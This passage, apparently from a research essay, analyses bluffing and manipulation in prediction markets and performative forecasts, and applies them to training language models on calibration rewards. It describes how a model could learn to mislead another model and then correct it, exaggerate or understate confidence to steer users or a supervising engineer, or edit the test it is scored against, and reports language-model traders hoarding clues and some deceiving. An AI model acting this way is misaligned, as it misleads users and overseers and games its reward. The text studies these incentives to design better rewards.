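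2. Bob's expected payment equals the uncertainty about his signal given Alice's report, minus the uncertainty about his signal given the outcome. Uncertainty here means entropy, the expected log penalty of an honest forecaster.
3. Alice can't affect the second quantity. She can reduce the first by making her report more informative about Bob's signal.
4. Her report can't contain more information about his signal than her own signal does. An honest report reveals her signal completely, so it leaves Bob the least.

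Ban found another important case, in which no forecaster can gain by misreporting under the log reward, however many reports each one makes. The forecasters predict a quantity such as a company's earnings. All the signals and the quantity must follow a joint normal distribution, the variances must be public, and the schedule of reports must be fixed in advance.

A forecaster can't profit from lying in this case, because other people's information shrinks the error before she can correct it. Suppose the public forecast has a variance of 4 after Alice's first report and 1 after Bob's. If Alice shifts her stated mean by c = 2, she loses c²/(2 × 4) = 0.5. Bob's report then shrinks the error in the public mean in proportion to the variance, from 2 to 0.5, so Alice gains only 0.5²/(2 × 1) = 0.125 by correcting it. In general, the gain equals the loss multiplied by the ratio of the later variance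 to the earlier one. This ratio is never above 1, so the gain never exceeds the loss.

Forecasters can gain by misleading each other even when each signal is normal on its own, as Ban's counterexample shows. Alice's signal is the true value plus an error. Bob's signal is the true value plus either the same error or its exact opposite, with equal chance, and a little noise. If the signals seem to differ, Bob concludes that the errors are opposite and reports the value halfway between the signals with great confidence. By shifting her first report, Alice can make the signals seem to differ when they match. Bob then becomes confident in a wrong value, and the less noise there is, the more Alice earns by correcting him.

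### Substitutes and complements

These examples differ in how the value of Alice's information changes once Bob has reported. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) calls signals substitutes if each becomes less valuable when the other is known, and complements if each becomes more valuable. A signal's value is how much it raises an honest forecaster's expected score. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are probably substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close.

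The table gives the value of Alice's signal before and after Bob reveals his. In the first two rows, Alice and Bob each have a test that is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In the third row, they forecast whether two fair coins both landed on heads. The market starts at the event's initial probability.

| Event | Brier, before Bob | Brier, after Bob | Log, before Bob | Log, after Bob |
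|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, initially 50% likely | 0.160 | 0.035 | 0.368 | 0.146 |
| Fault, initially 1% likely | 0.0007 | 0.0029 | 0.0172 | 0.0153 |
| Two heads | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.216 | 0.347 |

In the first row, Alice does best to report at once. In the third, she earns more by waiting until Bob has reported. In the second, her best choice depends on the scoring rule. A single positive test raises the probability of a rare fault from 0.01 to about 0.08, which barely changes the Brier reward, but a second one raises it to 0.45. The tests are therefore complements under the Brier reward, so Alice should wait, but they are substitutes under the log reward. The guarantee for conditionally independent signals thus holds for the log reward but not for the Brier reward that RLCR uses.

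Chen and Waggoner prove that strict substitutes lead everyone to reveal their information as early as possible in every equilibrium, while strict complements lead everyone to delay. These results require the signals to remain substitutes or complements even when a forecaster reveals only part of her signal or adds noise to it. The signals must also be distinguishable, so that forecasters can infer them from honest reports. If signals are not substitutes in this strong sense, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium for at least one order of reporting. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) reaches the corresponding result for three rounds with the log reward, where Alice reveals her signal in the first round if the signals are substitutes and in the third if they are complements.

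Chen and Waggoner show that a market designer cannot always find a scoring rule that makes a given set of signals substitutes. In the game with two bits, for example, almost all the value comes from knowing both bits, whatever the scoring rule.

Complements are common when separate facts jointly determine the outcome, as votes determine an election. Chen and colleagues show that if such signals are independent, reporting honestly right away is not an equilibrium under the log reward whenever someone can report more than once. If there is also no fixed last round, no equilibrium reveals all the information after a finite number of reports. *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (Gao, Zhang and Chen, 2013) shows that when the number of rounds is fixed, each forecaster in equilibrium reveals nothing until everyone whose last turn comes before hers has finished. The proof requires every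 signal to be informative on its own, and Bob's bit in the first example is not.

### Discounting later trades

An operator can make delay less profitable by reducing payments more with each round. The University Record's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows* reported that Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami had proposed an early version of this idea, charging people for later trades. In the scheme that Chen and colleagues analyse, the first payment counts in full, the second is multiplied by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, and the third by δ².

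In the coin game with the Brier reward, Alice expects 0.063 from an honest report in the first round and 0.125 × δ² from waiting until the third. Waiting is therefore worse if δ is below about 0.71. The same threshold applies to pretending to have heads if Bob trusts her report. But in the game with two bits, a lie earns −0.03 + δ², so it beats honesty unless δ is below 0.2. A δ that low reduces the third-round reward to less than a twenty-fifth of its original value.

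A milder discount can still help, even if it doesn't make every report honest. Chen and colleagues study two forecasters with independent signals and the log reward. They prove that in every equilibrium, the expected gap between the public forecast and the one that uses both signals shrinks exponentially with the number of trades. The speed depends on the discount and on how complementary the signals are. Chen and colleagues measure complementarity by adding what each signal is worth on its own and dividing by what both are worth together. This ratio is 0.77 for the two fair coins. If payments halve after each pair of trades, at most 47% of the initial gap remains after the first pair.

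Discounting reduces the reward for reporting new evidence that arrives late as much as it reduces the reward for correcting a lie, so forecasters have less reason to look for such evidence. This matters for a language model working on a long task, because its most informative evidence may come from tests it runs near the end.

### What carries over to language models

A model has the same incentive as Alice if a user or another model acts on its early report and the model earns more when it corrects an error that the report caused.

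Suppose a coding model and a reviewing model share a forecast of whether a patch will work. The coding model can see which library version the program uses, the reviewer can see which version the patch requires, and the patch works only if the two match. If a trainer rewards each model for improving the shared forecast and the coding model reports twice, it can gain by misleading the reviewer and then correcting the forecast. The same could happen with a user if the trainer rewards a model for how much its final report improves on the user's own estimate, because making that estimate worse first leaves more room to improve it.

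This second motive disappears if a model is rewarded with the score of each of its own reports. In the game with two bits, Alice would expect 0.76 for an honest first report and 1 for her final report, a total of 1.76. The lie would reduce the first score to 0.72 and leave the second at 1. Bob's error would not increase her reward, because his score is not subtracted from hers. She might still gain from a false report in other ways, for example if it led Bob to share more information or changed the outcome.

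A trainer could instead reward both models for the improvement from the starting forecast to the final one. Neither would then gain from the other's errors, but only the final forecast's score would count, as with a single forecaster rewarded for improvements.

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave groups of three language models private clues and let them trade in markets with the log scoring rule. The models could also post public comments and leave private notes for their own later turns. In 99% of the markets, the average public comment was shorter than the average private note, which Galanis calls information hoarding. This is weak evidence that the models withheld information strategically, since a model might write a short comment for many reasons. But a judge model that read the comments found some direct deception about the clues.

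The models did not seem to follow a plan across rounds. They revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets, where rounds 3 and 6 were not the last. They also did not reveal more on their own last turns, when honesty would not have reduced their payment. Telling them to maximise their payment over all future rounds, instead of only the current one, had no measurable effect on the market's accuracy or on how they communicated.

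These models were following prompts and had not been trained on the market's payments. A model that can't plan a bluff might still learn to bluff through reinforcement learning. This could happen if it occasionally misreports by chance and earns enough from the later correction that training reinforces the false report too.

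## What experiments on manipulated prediction markets found

The theory of bluffing predicts when a forecaster can gain by misleading others. Experiments can test whether people actually do it, and whether other traders repair the damage. Economists use the word manipulation for three different acts:

- Price manipulation: a trader moves the price for a reason outside the market. For example, a politician bets on himself so that he looks likely to win.
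- Bluffing: a trader misreports to earn more inside the market, as Alice does when she misleads Bob and then corrects him.
- Outcome manipulation: a trader changes the event on which the market pays.

### Random bets in 817 markets

Price manipulation does little harm if other traders quickly correct the price. To find out whether they do, Rasooly and Rozzi placed random bets on Manifold, a website where users create and trade in thousands of markets (*How manipulable are prediction markets?*, 2025). Manifold used its own currency, which users could buy with dollars and donate to charity but could not cash out.

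The researchers chose 817 yes-or-no markets with at least ten traders each. They raised the price by 5 percentage points in about a third of them, lowered it by 5 points in another third and left the rest alone. No bet cost more than about $2. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

The average gap between the raised and the lowered markets fell from just under 10 points in the hour of the bets to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The 60-day estimate is the least precise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 points. Other traders therefore undid about a quarter of the change in the first week and less than half of it in two months.

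Some kinds of market recovered faster. The table shows the gap that remained after a week.

| Feature of the market | Gap with the feature | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had traded in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points |
| The same question was on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 5.3 points | 7.7 points |
| At least the median number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
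| At least the median number of comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points |
| At least the median trading volume | 6.9 points | 8.1 points |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers did not assign these features at random, so something else about the markets may explain the differences.

The small size of the bets may help explain why the price changes lasted. If a market pays for improvements in the Brier reward, a trader who corrects a 5-point error earns 0.05² = 0.0025 on average, while one who corrects a 20-point error earns sixteen times as much. Manifold uses a different pricing formula, but correcting a small error there also earns little, and few traders can tell 0.55 from 0.50. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a very large change would have looked less believable and might not have lasted.

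The researchers repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency users could exchange for dollars, moving prices by 4 points. In markets where they had raised the price, it was still higher six days later. Among markets with recent trading, 43% of the change had disappeared, compared with 51% in the main experiment. Real money therefore did not obviously make prices harder to manipulate.

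### Why earlier studies were more reassuring

Earlier field experiments were smaller or shorter. Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks in the 1990s and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed 15 bets in two linked election markets, too few to detect a small lasting effect.

The best-known laboratory study, by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter in 2006, found that manipulators did not make prices less accurate. Some traders earned a bonus that depended on the median price, which gave them a reason to distort it, but the other traders expected this and discounted the biased orders.

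Hanson, Oprea and Porter compared prices with a true value that they had chosen, while Rasooly and Rozzi compared prices that they had pushed in opposite directions with each other. These measures can give different results because a price can stay 3 points too high without much loss of accuracy. The laboratory traders also each had a private clue and knew that manipulators were present, whereas nobody had warned the traders on Manifold. Many of them probably treated the new price as evidence.

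*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) adds that prices in the earlier laboratory markets did not fully combine the traders' clues even without manipulators, so manipulators had less accuracy to reduce. It also describes an experiment by Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and David Porter in which manipulators did make prices completely uninformative. Inexperienced observers who used those prices made forecasts that were negatively correlated with the truth.

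In theory, a manipulator can raise a prediction market's average accuracy, but only if someone can profit from correcting the price. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, model traders who don't know which price the manipulator wants. When the manipulator's target is harder to predict, informed traders can earn more by correcting the price, so more traders make the effort to become informed.

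Evidence from real manipulation attempts is harder to interpret, because nobody knows what the price would otherwise have been. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) found signs that a single large trader manipulated a market on the 2012 US presidential election, but a trader who was simply very confident might have placed similar bets.

### When people only suspect manipulation

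Manipulation can also do harm by making people distrust accurate prices. Choo and colleagues tested this with eight traders and four managers in each session. One of three equally likely states was true. Half the traders learned that one of the false states was false, and the other half learned this about the other, so together they had enough information to identify the true state. They then traded three securities, one for each state.

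The managers saw the prices and voted on a policy. Each manager earned 400 units if the group chose the policy that matched the true state, lost 400 if it chose either of the others, and earned 100 if it kept the status quo. In some rounds, two of the traders were manipulators, who would each earn 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half of the sessions, everyone knew whether manipulators were present. In the other half, managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of it.

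| Manipulators | Did managers know? | True state had the highest price | Votes that followed the highest price | Average payoff from votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Yes | 93% | 89% | 312 |
| Absent | No | 95% | 76% | 237 |
| Present | Yes | 75% | 59% | Below 100 |
| Present | No | 68% | 58% | Below 100 |

In the second row, the prices were as reliable as in the first, but the managers followed them less often. They earned only 63% of what they would have earned by always choosing the policy with the highest price.

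Managers had good reason to be cautious when manipulators were present, but they were too cautious. A manager who follows the highest price expects to earn 400p − 400(1 − p) units, where p is the chance that this price indicates the true state. This is more than the 100 units from the status quo if p is above 0.625, which it was on average, even with manipulators. But reliability varied, and in five of the fourteen sessions managers would have earned more from the status quo.

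Caution also can't explain why managers voted against the market. When they knew manipulators were present, 30% of their votes were for a policy that did not have the highest price, compared with 8% when they knew there were none. Their average payoff was lower than it would have been if they had ignored the prices and always kept the status quo.

Users might react to a language model in the same way. If they know that a model had an incentive during training to exaggerate its confidence, they may disregard even its accurate reports. A developer would then have to make the reports honest and also convince users that they are.

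### Few tests of bluffing

Laboratory tests of bluffing are rare. Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, ran markets with scoring rules and varied how they divided information among traders. According to the theory, traders should delay and bluff more when their signals are complements.

When traders took turns in a fixed order, they delayed more with complementary signals, as predicted, and the market combined their information more slowly. But Jian and Sami found no support for the prediction that traders would also bluff more. When traders could act at any time, neither prediction held. Markets with a fixed order were also more accurate than those without one.

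One possible reason is that delaying is easier to discover than bluffing. A trader can see that waiting will give her more information, but to profit from a bluff she must predict how others will interpret it and then work out the truth from their response. The result is weak evidence about a model rewarded in the same way, because the model doesn't need to plan a bluff to learn one.

### Traders who vote on the outcome

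A forecaster who can influence the event can also make her forecast come true. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, study a market that predicts the average of two votes. Suppose Alice and Bob each rate a course as good (1) or bad (0). Before they vote, Alice can change the market's forecast of the average rating, then Bob can do the same. The forecast starts at 0.5, and the market pays for improvements in the Brier reward.

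If Alice raises the forecast, say to 0.75, her best vote is 1, whatever she thinks of the course. Bob can infer how she will vote, so he can choose his own vote and predict the average exactly.

- If he votes 1, the average is 1. He moves the forecast to 1 and earns (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625.
- If he votes 0, the average is 0.5. He moves the forecast to 0.5 and earns (0.5 − 0.75)² = 0.0625.

Bob earns more by voting with Alice at any forecast between 0.5 and 0.75, and at 0.75 he is indifferent. If she moves the forecast to 0.75 and he votes with her, she earns (1 − 0.5)² − (1 − 0.75)² = 0.1875. If she went above 0.75, Bob would vote 0 and she would lose money. She therefore stops at 0.75, which leaves Bob just enough profit to cooperate, and together they collect the full 0.25 that the operator can pay. The final forecast matches the outcome exactly, even though both of them may have disliked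 the course.

Chakraborty and Das also consider the case where Bob may not trade, and votes honestly if he doesn't. If Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that he likes the course, she aims for collusion when the chance that he will trade is above about 5%. Below that, she sets the forecast to the average rating she actually expects, but still chooses her vote to suit her trade.

*Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, gives two examples of real markets with this incentive. In one experiment, students traded on the ratings that students gave their instructors. On the Augur platform, the people who vote on what happened can also bet on it. The paper's model shows what would be profitable in such markets, but not how often people collude. Two language models would have the same incentive if they jointly graded a piece of work and a trainer rewarded them for predicting the grade.

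### Pushing the price of Bitcoin

The best-documented case of outcome manipulation comes from Polymarket, a large prediction market. In February 2026, it launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start, and nothing otherwise. At first, a single price reading at the end decided the result. Someone who held the contract could buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push that reading above the starting price. Her gain on the contract could exceed any small loss on the Bitcoin.

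Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that many traders probably manipulated settlement. After the contracts launched, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. The increase was almost four times as large when the contract was still priced near even, so a small price change could decide the outcome. In those cases, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a change caused by real news would have lasted.

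The researchers classed a period as manipulated if its net order flow in the last ten seconds, relative to the usual flow in that period, was in the top 10%. When the late orders in these periods went against a side the market had given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. Heavy trading on real news could also overturn some favourites, so this comparison doesn't prove manipulation by itself. Hedging is an unlikely explanation, because an almost-decided contract leaves very little risk to hedge.

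The strongest evidence came when Polymarket changed the rule for deciding results. Since 14 August 2026, the result has depended on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so pushing the price in the last ten seconds has only a sixth of its former effect. Most of the unusual late trading then disappeared, and the remaining pushes no longer overturned favourites more often than in normal periods. Longer contracts were also safer. At the close of Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which used the same rule as the original five-minute one, order flow rose by only about 7%.

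Dai and colleagues identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators because they made money in the manipulated periods. Over two months, these accounts gained $8.2 million in those periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million, and broke even the rest of the time. Selecting accounts by their profits can exaggerate the gains, since some of the winners may just have been lucky.

If a trainer scores a coding agent's confidence against a single test at the end of a task, and the agent can edit that test, it can similarly report high confidence and then make the test pass. As with the Bitcoin contract, the trainer can reduce the incentive by making the outcome harder to manipulate, for example by using several tests that the agent can't edit.

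### A conversation without rival traders

More than half of the price change on Manifold remained after 60 days, even though traders could profit by correcting it. A user who talks to one model usually has no other forecaster to correct the model. Hanson and Oprea's reason for optimism does not apply here either, because nobody earns more by becoming informed when the model exaggerates.

In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, whether a manipulated price recovers depends on traders' independent beliefs. In one version, each trader's belief is a weighted average of the market price and her own prior view. If traders give the price a weight of 1, a manipulated price never moves back. A user who can't judge a model's answer is close to this extreme.

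Suppose a user thinks a fix has a 0.5 chance of working and gives the model's report a weight of 0.8. An honest report of 0.7 moves the user's belief to 0.66, and an exaggerated report of 0.9 moves it to 0.82. The user could correct the error by running a test or asking an independent model, much as Manifold traders could look at Metaculus.

A proper scoring rule penalises the model for the exaggeration only once the outcome is known, and by then the user may have applied the fix. The penalty can make similar reports less likely in future, unless the model gained more elsewhere in the conversation.

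We also can't infer from the experiments how often a trained model would manipulate its reports. Only about one Polymarket account in 300 met the researchers' test for a likely manipulator, but if training reinforced a manipulative strategy in a language model, every copy of that model could use it.

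## Reports that change the outcome they predict

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts if people read it and act on it. For example, a public forecast of high inflation can lead people to buy goods early, which raises prices. Researchers call such predictions performative. A proper scoring rule does not guarantee honest reports of performative predictions, even if the forecaster makes only one report and does nothing else to influence the outcome.

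If a forecaster reports probability p, the event then happens with some probability f(p). For tomorrow's weather, f(p) is the same whatever she reports. For a performative prediction, her belief depends on what she is about to announce, so it is less obvious what an honest report would be. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as the standard. A report p is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning it is still accurate after she announces it. A continuous f has at least one fixed point, and it has exactly one if changing the report always changes the probability by a smaller amount.

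### Why the accurate report does not earn the most

Suppose an analyst publishes the probability that a new product will meet its sales target, and shops order more of the product when her forecast is high. Let f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p. The only fixed point is 0.6, because 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.6. If the analyst earns the Brier reward, she expects the honest score for the new probability minus the squared error of her report:

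G(f(p)) − (p − f(p))².

| Report | Probability after the report | Honest expected score | Squared error | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.7549 | 0.0049 | 0.7500 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.7600 | 0 | 0.7600 |
| 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.7650 | 0.0028 | 0.7623 |
| 0.75 | 0.645 | 0.7710 | 0.0110 | 0.7600 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.7984 | 0.0784 | 0.7200 |

The analyst's expected score is highest when she reports 0.675, although the true probability is then only 0.6225. Her exaggeration makes the event more predictable, and honest reports have a higher expected score for more predictable events. A slight exaggeration always raises her expected score here, because the gain is proportional to the exaggeration, while the penalty depends on the square of the error and is negligible when the error is small.

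At the best report, the expected reward has a slope of zero. Unless that report is 0 or 1, this gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) · (p − ½).

The error is thus the slope of f, which measures how strongly the report influences the event, multiplied by the report's distance from 0.5. In the example, it is 0.3 × 0.175 = 0.0525. The forecaster exaggerates if f slopes upward and moves her report towards 0.5 if it slopes downward. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives the example of a candidate whose supporters stay at home because of a forecast that she will almost certainly win.

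Sometimes the best report is a probability of 1. If the slope were still 0.3 but the fixed point were 0.8, the analyst would do best to report 1, and the product would then meet its target with probability 0.86.

The same incentive can do real damage in the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, where a newspaper's AI forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money. They set

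f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the Brier reward, the AI expects 0.91 for announcing either 0.1 or 0.9. It expects 0.946 for announcing that a run is certain, because enough readers then withdraw their money to make a run happen with probability 0.946. No other forecast makes a run more likely.

### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 has the highest reward. Such a point can be optimal only if f is flat there or G is at its minimum there. For the Brier reward, G is lowest at 0.5.

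They also bound the error. For a yes-or-no event, the best report differs from the resulting probability by at most

|f′(p)| · |G′(p)| / G″(p).

G′, the slope of the honest expected score, measures how much the forecaster gains by moving the probability. G″, the curvature, determines how heavily the rule penalises misreporting. The error is at most half the slope of f under the Brier reward, and at most about 0.22 times that slope under the log reward. In the sales example, switching to the log reward only lowers the best report from 0.675 to 0.666.

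For yes-or-no events, a trainer can make the error as small as she likes by choosing a G with enough curvature relative to its slope. If G(p) = e^(30p), for example, the analyst's best report is 0.614, and the true probability is then 0.604. But the expected penalty for the same exaggeration is 148 times as large at a belief of 2/3 as at 1/2, and about 26 billion times as large at 0.9 as at 0.1. A model trained with this reward would have almost no incentive to get low probabilities right. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such small errors has this problem, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

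With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. With two outcomes, the forecaster can only raise or lower one number, but with three she can also shift her report in a direction that leaves G unchanged, and this shift may make the outcome more predictable. When her influence on the outcome is weak, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to the strength of that influence. A report about success or failure has two outcomes, but a report that also distinguishes a harmless failure from one that deletes data has three.

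Oesterheld and colleagues simulated the Brier reward to see how large the errors typically are. With two outcomes and a linear f, the worst error matched the bound for slopes up to 0.5, where it reached 0.25. At higher slopes the worst error shrank, because the outcome probabilities followed the forecast more closely. With five outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear functions, the distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. Moving 0.07 of probability from one outcome to another gives a distance of about 0.10.

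These functions were random, so the simulations don't measure how strongly users react to a language model's reports. A developer could measure this by showing people randomly chosen predictions and testing whether the outcomes differ, as *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes. The paper assumes that the effect is the same for every case, but experts and beginners may well react differently when a model reports uncertainty.

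### When doubt brings help

Low forecasts can lead people to intervene. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a school system in which students with a low predicted chance of success are more likely to receive support, which changes their results. Similarly, if an AI agent reports doubt to a supervisor, the supervisor could step in and change the outcome.

Suppose a coding agent completes a task with probability 0.4 on its own and 0.9 with help from an engineer. She is more likely to help when the agent sounds doubtful: if it reports c, she helps with probability 1 − c. The chance of success is then

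f(c) = 0.4c + 0.9(1 − c) = 0.9 − 0.5c,

and the only accurate report is 0.6. The table compares it with the best reports under the Brier reward and under RLCR, which adds a reward of 1 for success.

| | Report | Chance of success | Chance that the engineer helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Best report, Brier reward | 0.575 | 0.6125 | 0.425 |
| Best report, RLCR | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.55 |

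Under the Brier reward, the agent slightly understates its confidence, because help makes success more predictable. Under RLCR, it understates its confidence by more than 0.2. The reward for success keeps a model from failing on purpose, but here it also gives the agent a reason to exaggerate its doubts. More tasks succeed as a result, but the engineer spends more time helping and gets a misleading report.

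There may also be no accurate report. If the engineer helps exactly when the report is below 0.5, any report below 0.5 leads to a success rate of 0.9, and any other report leads to 0.4.

### Audits and repeated trials

One possible remedy is to penalise reports that turn out to be false. Chan models an audit that is more likely to catch a forecaster the further her report is from the true probability. In the sales example, suppose this adds an expected penalty of k(p − 0.6)² to the Brier reward. The analyst's best report is then

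0.6 + 0.03/(k + 0.4).

Without audits, this is 0.675. With k = 2.6, it is 0.61, but no finite penalty brings it to exactly 0.6, because the audit penalty is also a squared error and so is also negligible for a small exaggeration. Chan proves that the same is true of every strictly proper rule in this model, unless the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

Paying the analyst a flat fee solves this problem. She then gains nothing from making the event predictable, so even a small audit penalty makes 0.6 her best report. But as Chan acknowledges, the audit assumes some knowledge of the true probability, and an auditor who already knew it would not need the analyst.

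A trainer who can repeat the event doesn't need to know the probability. Boeken and colleagues propose estimating how far a forecast is from the probability it brings about, and penalising only that distance. Suppose a trainer runs the same task twice, independently, after the same report c, and observes outcomes y₁ and y₂. Their formula then reduces to a penalty of

(c − y₁)(c − y₂).

On average, the product equals (c − f(c))², which is zero only if the report is a fixed point of f. An ordinary Brier penalty also includes f(c)(1 − f(c)), the part due to chance, which a forecaster can reduce by making the event more predictable. In the product, that part averages to zero because the two runs are independent.

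This could work for a coding agent in a test environment with a simulated engineer. It is much harder with real people, because they would have to react to the same report twice without remembering the first time. If the trainer also rewards success, the agent again has a reason to exaggerate its doubts.

### Scoring only reports that nobody sees

A report can't influence people who never see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use this fact to design a question-answering AI that gains nothing by manipulating its users. On a few randomly chosen occasions, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, people see the answer, but the AI earns no reward. The AI therefore earns the most by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

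Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a public prediction of 6 raised a company's profit from 6 to 7.8. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its public predictions stayed inaccurate.

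The engineer would have the same problem. Suppose she helps with one task in five when she sees no report, so the chance of success is 0.5 and the agent learns to report 0.5. But when she sees this report, she helps with half the tasks, and the chance of success rises to 0.65.

The trainer can also withhold help in the hidden cases. The agent would then learn to report 0.4, its chance of success without help, which helps someone decide whether to step in. But some of those tasks will fail because nobody helped, and the trainer learns nothing from the reports she doesn't hide. If she hides one report in a hundred, she needs a hundred tasks for each score.

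### A forecast for each response

An agent could instead tell the engineer that its chance of success is 0.4 if she doesn't help and 0.9 if she does. Both numbers are accurate whatever she decides. Boeken and colleagues prove that an accurate conditional forecast of this kind always exists if the report affects the outcome only through the response, and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. The second condition can easily fail. For example, if the engineer mostly helps with hard tasks, the success rate among the tasks she helped with is lower than the rate her help would produce on typical tasks.

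The forecaster can still gain by steering the decision. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, traffic on one road is hard to predict, so a forecaster falsely warns of a terrible jam there. Drivers take a more predictable road, so nobody finds out that the warning was false. Similarly, suppose the engineer helps only if this raises the chance of success by at least 0.55. The true increase is 0.5, so she should leave the agent alone, which gives it an expected Brier reward of 0.76. If the agent falsely claims that its chance without help is only 0.3, she helps, so the trainer never scores that number and the agent's expected reward is 0.91.

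Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general. One repair is to reward the agent mainly for how well the decision turns out. If the engineer values the time she would spend helping at 0.55, then leaving the agent alone is worth 0.4 to her, and helping is worth 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35. The trainer can reward the agent with the value of her choice plus 0.04 times a Brier reward. Honesty then earns 0.430 on average, while steering her towards helping earns 0.386. The Brier part must be small enough that it never outweighs the difference in value between two decisions, so the trainer has to know what the engineer's time is worth and how close in value the options can be.

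*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses two forecasters so that the user's values don't need to be known. Each forecaster earns its own score minus the other's, so neither gains by steering the user towards a predictable outcome, which would raise both scores equally. For each possible action, the user believes the more favourable forecast. If one forecaster claims 0.3 without help and the other honestly reports 0.4, the engineer believes 0.4 and doesn't help. The first forecaster then loses 0.01 to the second.

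In a prediction market, a trader can gain by misleading the next trader. Hudson's forecasters report without seeing each other's reports, so neither can introduce an error and then correct it. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the user takes the action she would prefer if she knew the truth, and that the forecasts for that action are honest. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities.

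Hudson also trained small neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained with an ordinary score became accurate about the actions they steered the user towards and less accurate about the rest. Under the competitive score, accuracy kept improving for all the actions, and so did the user's results. The competitive score also removed most of the manipulation from networks that had already learned it. Hudson has not tested the method on real-world data.

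### When several reports are accurate

Even a forecaster with no incentive to lie may have to choose between fixed points. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both accurate once the newspaper prints them, but customers would much prefer the first. The penalty based on repeated trials is zero for both. A scoring rule that keeps errors small doesn't guarantee the outcome customers prefer either. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the honest expected score is a convex curve, so the fixed point with the best expected score is always the lowest or the highest, even when a different one would be better for the people involved.

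Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, separate prediction from the choice of what to announce. They propose a predictor whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The predictor estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and a separate program releases a number only if it would still be accurate once people had seen it. They note that there may be several such numbers or none, so the program still needs a rule for choosing. Other training procedures also settle on fixed points, where the report matches the outcome that follows it, by treating the outcome as given when they adjust a report.

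*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) suggests announcing a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For example, a founder might ask an AI how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will read the answer. If forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each prove accurate once announced, an AI that picks one of them is deciding the startup's chance of success. Heitzig's rule is to report the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on any part of it.

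Heitzig also considers the case where the AI must answer with an interval for the probability of a yes-or-no event. Suppose that higher forecasts never lower the probability, and that announcing an interval has no more extreme an effect than announcing the numbers within it. Then the interval runs from the probability if the AI says nothing to the fixed point reached by starting there and repeatedly announcing the latest probability. In the sales example, suppose the chance is 0.45 if the analyst publishes nothing. Announcing 0.45 changes it to 0.555, announcing 0.555 changes it to about 0.587, and so on towards 0.6. The analyst would therefore report the interval from 0.45 to 0.6. Its width reflects the forecast's influence, not how much the analyst knows.

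This method leaves the AI nothing to choose, but its answer can be hard to use. In Heitzig's version of the startup example, the chance of success is 0.4 if the AI gives no answer. The smallest set covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40, and leaves out both optimistic fixed points. A variant that includes every fixed point gives 0.10 to 0.90, which is too wide to help the founder much. The designer still has to choose between the two rules, which Heitzig calls a real modelling decision. The method also needs an estimate of what would happen after every possible announcement, but the AI only observes what happens after the one it makes.

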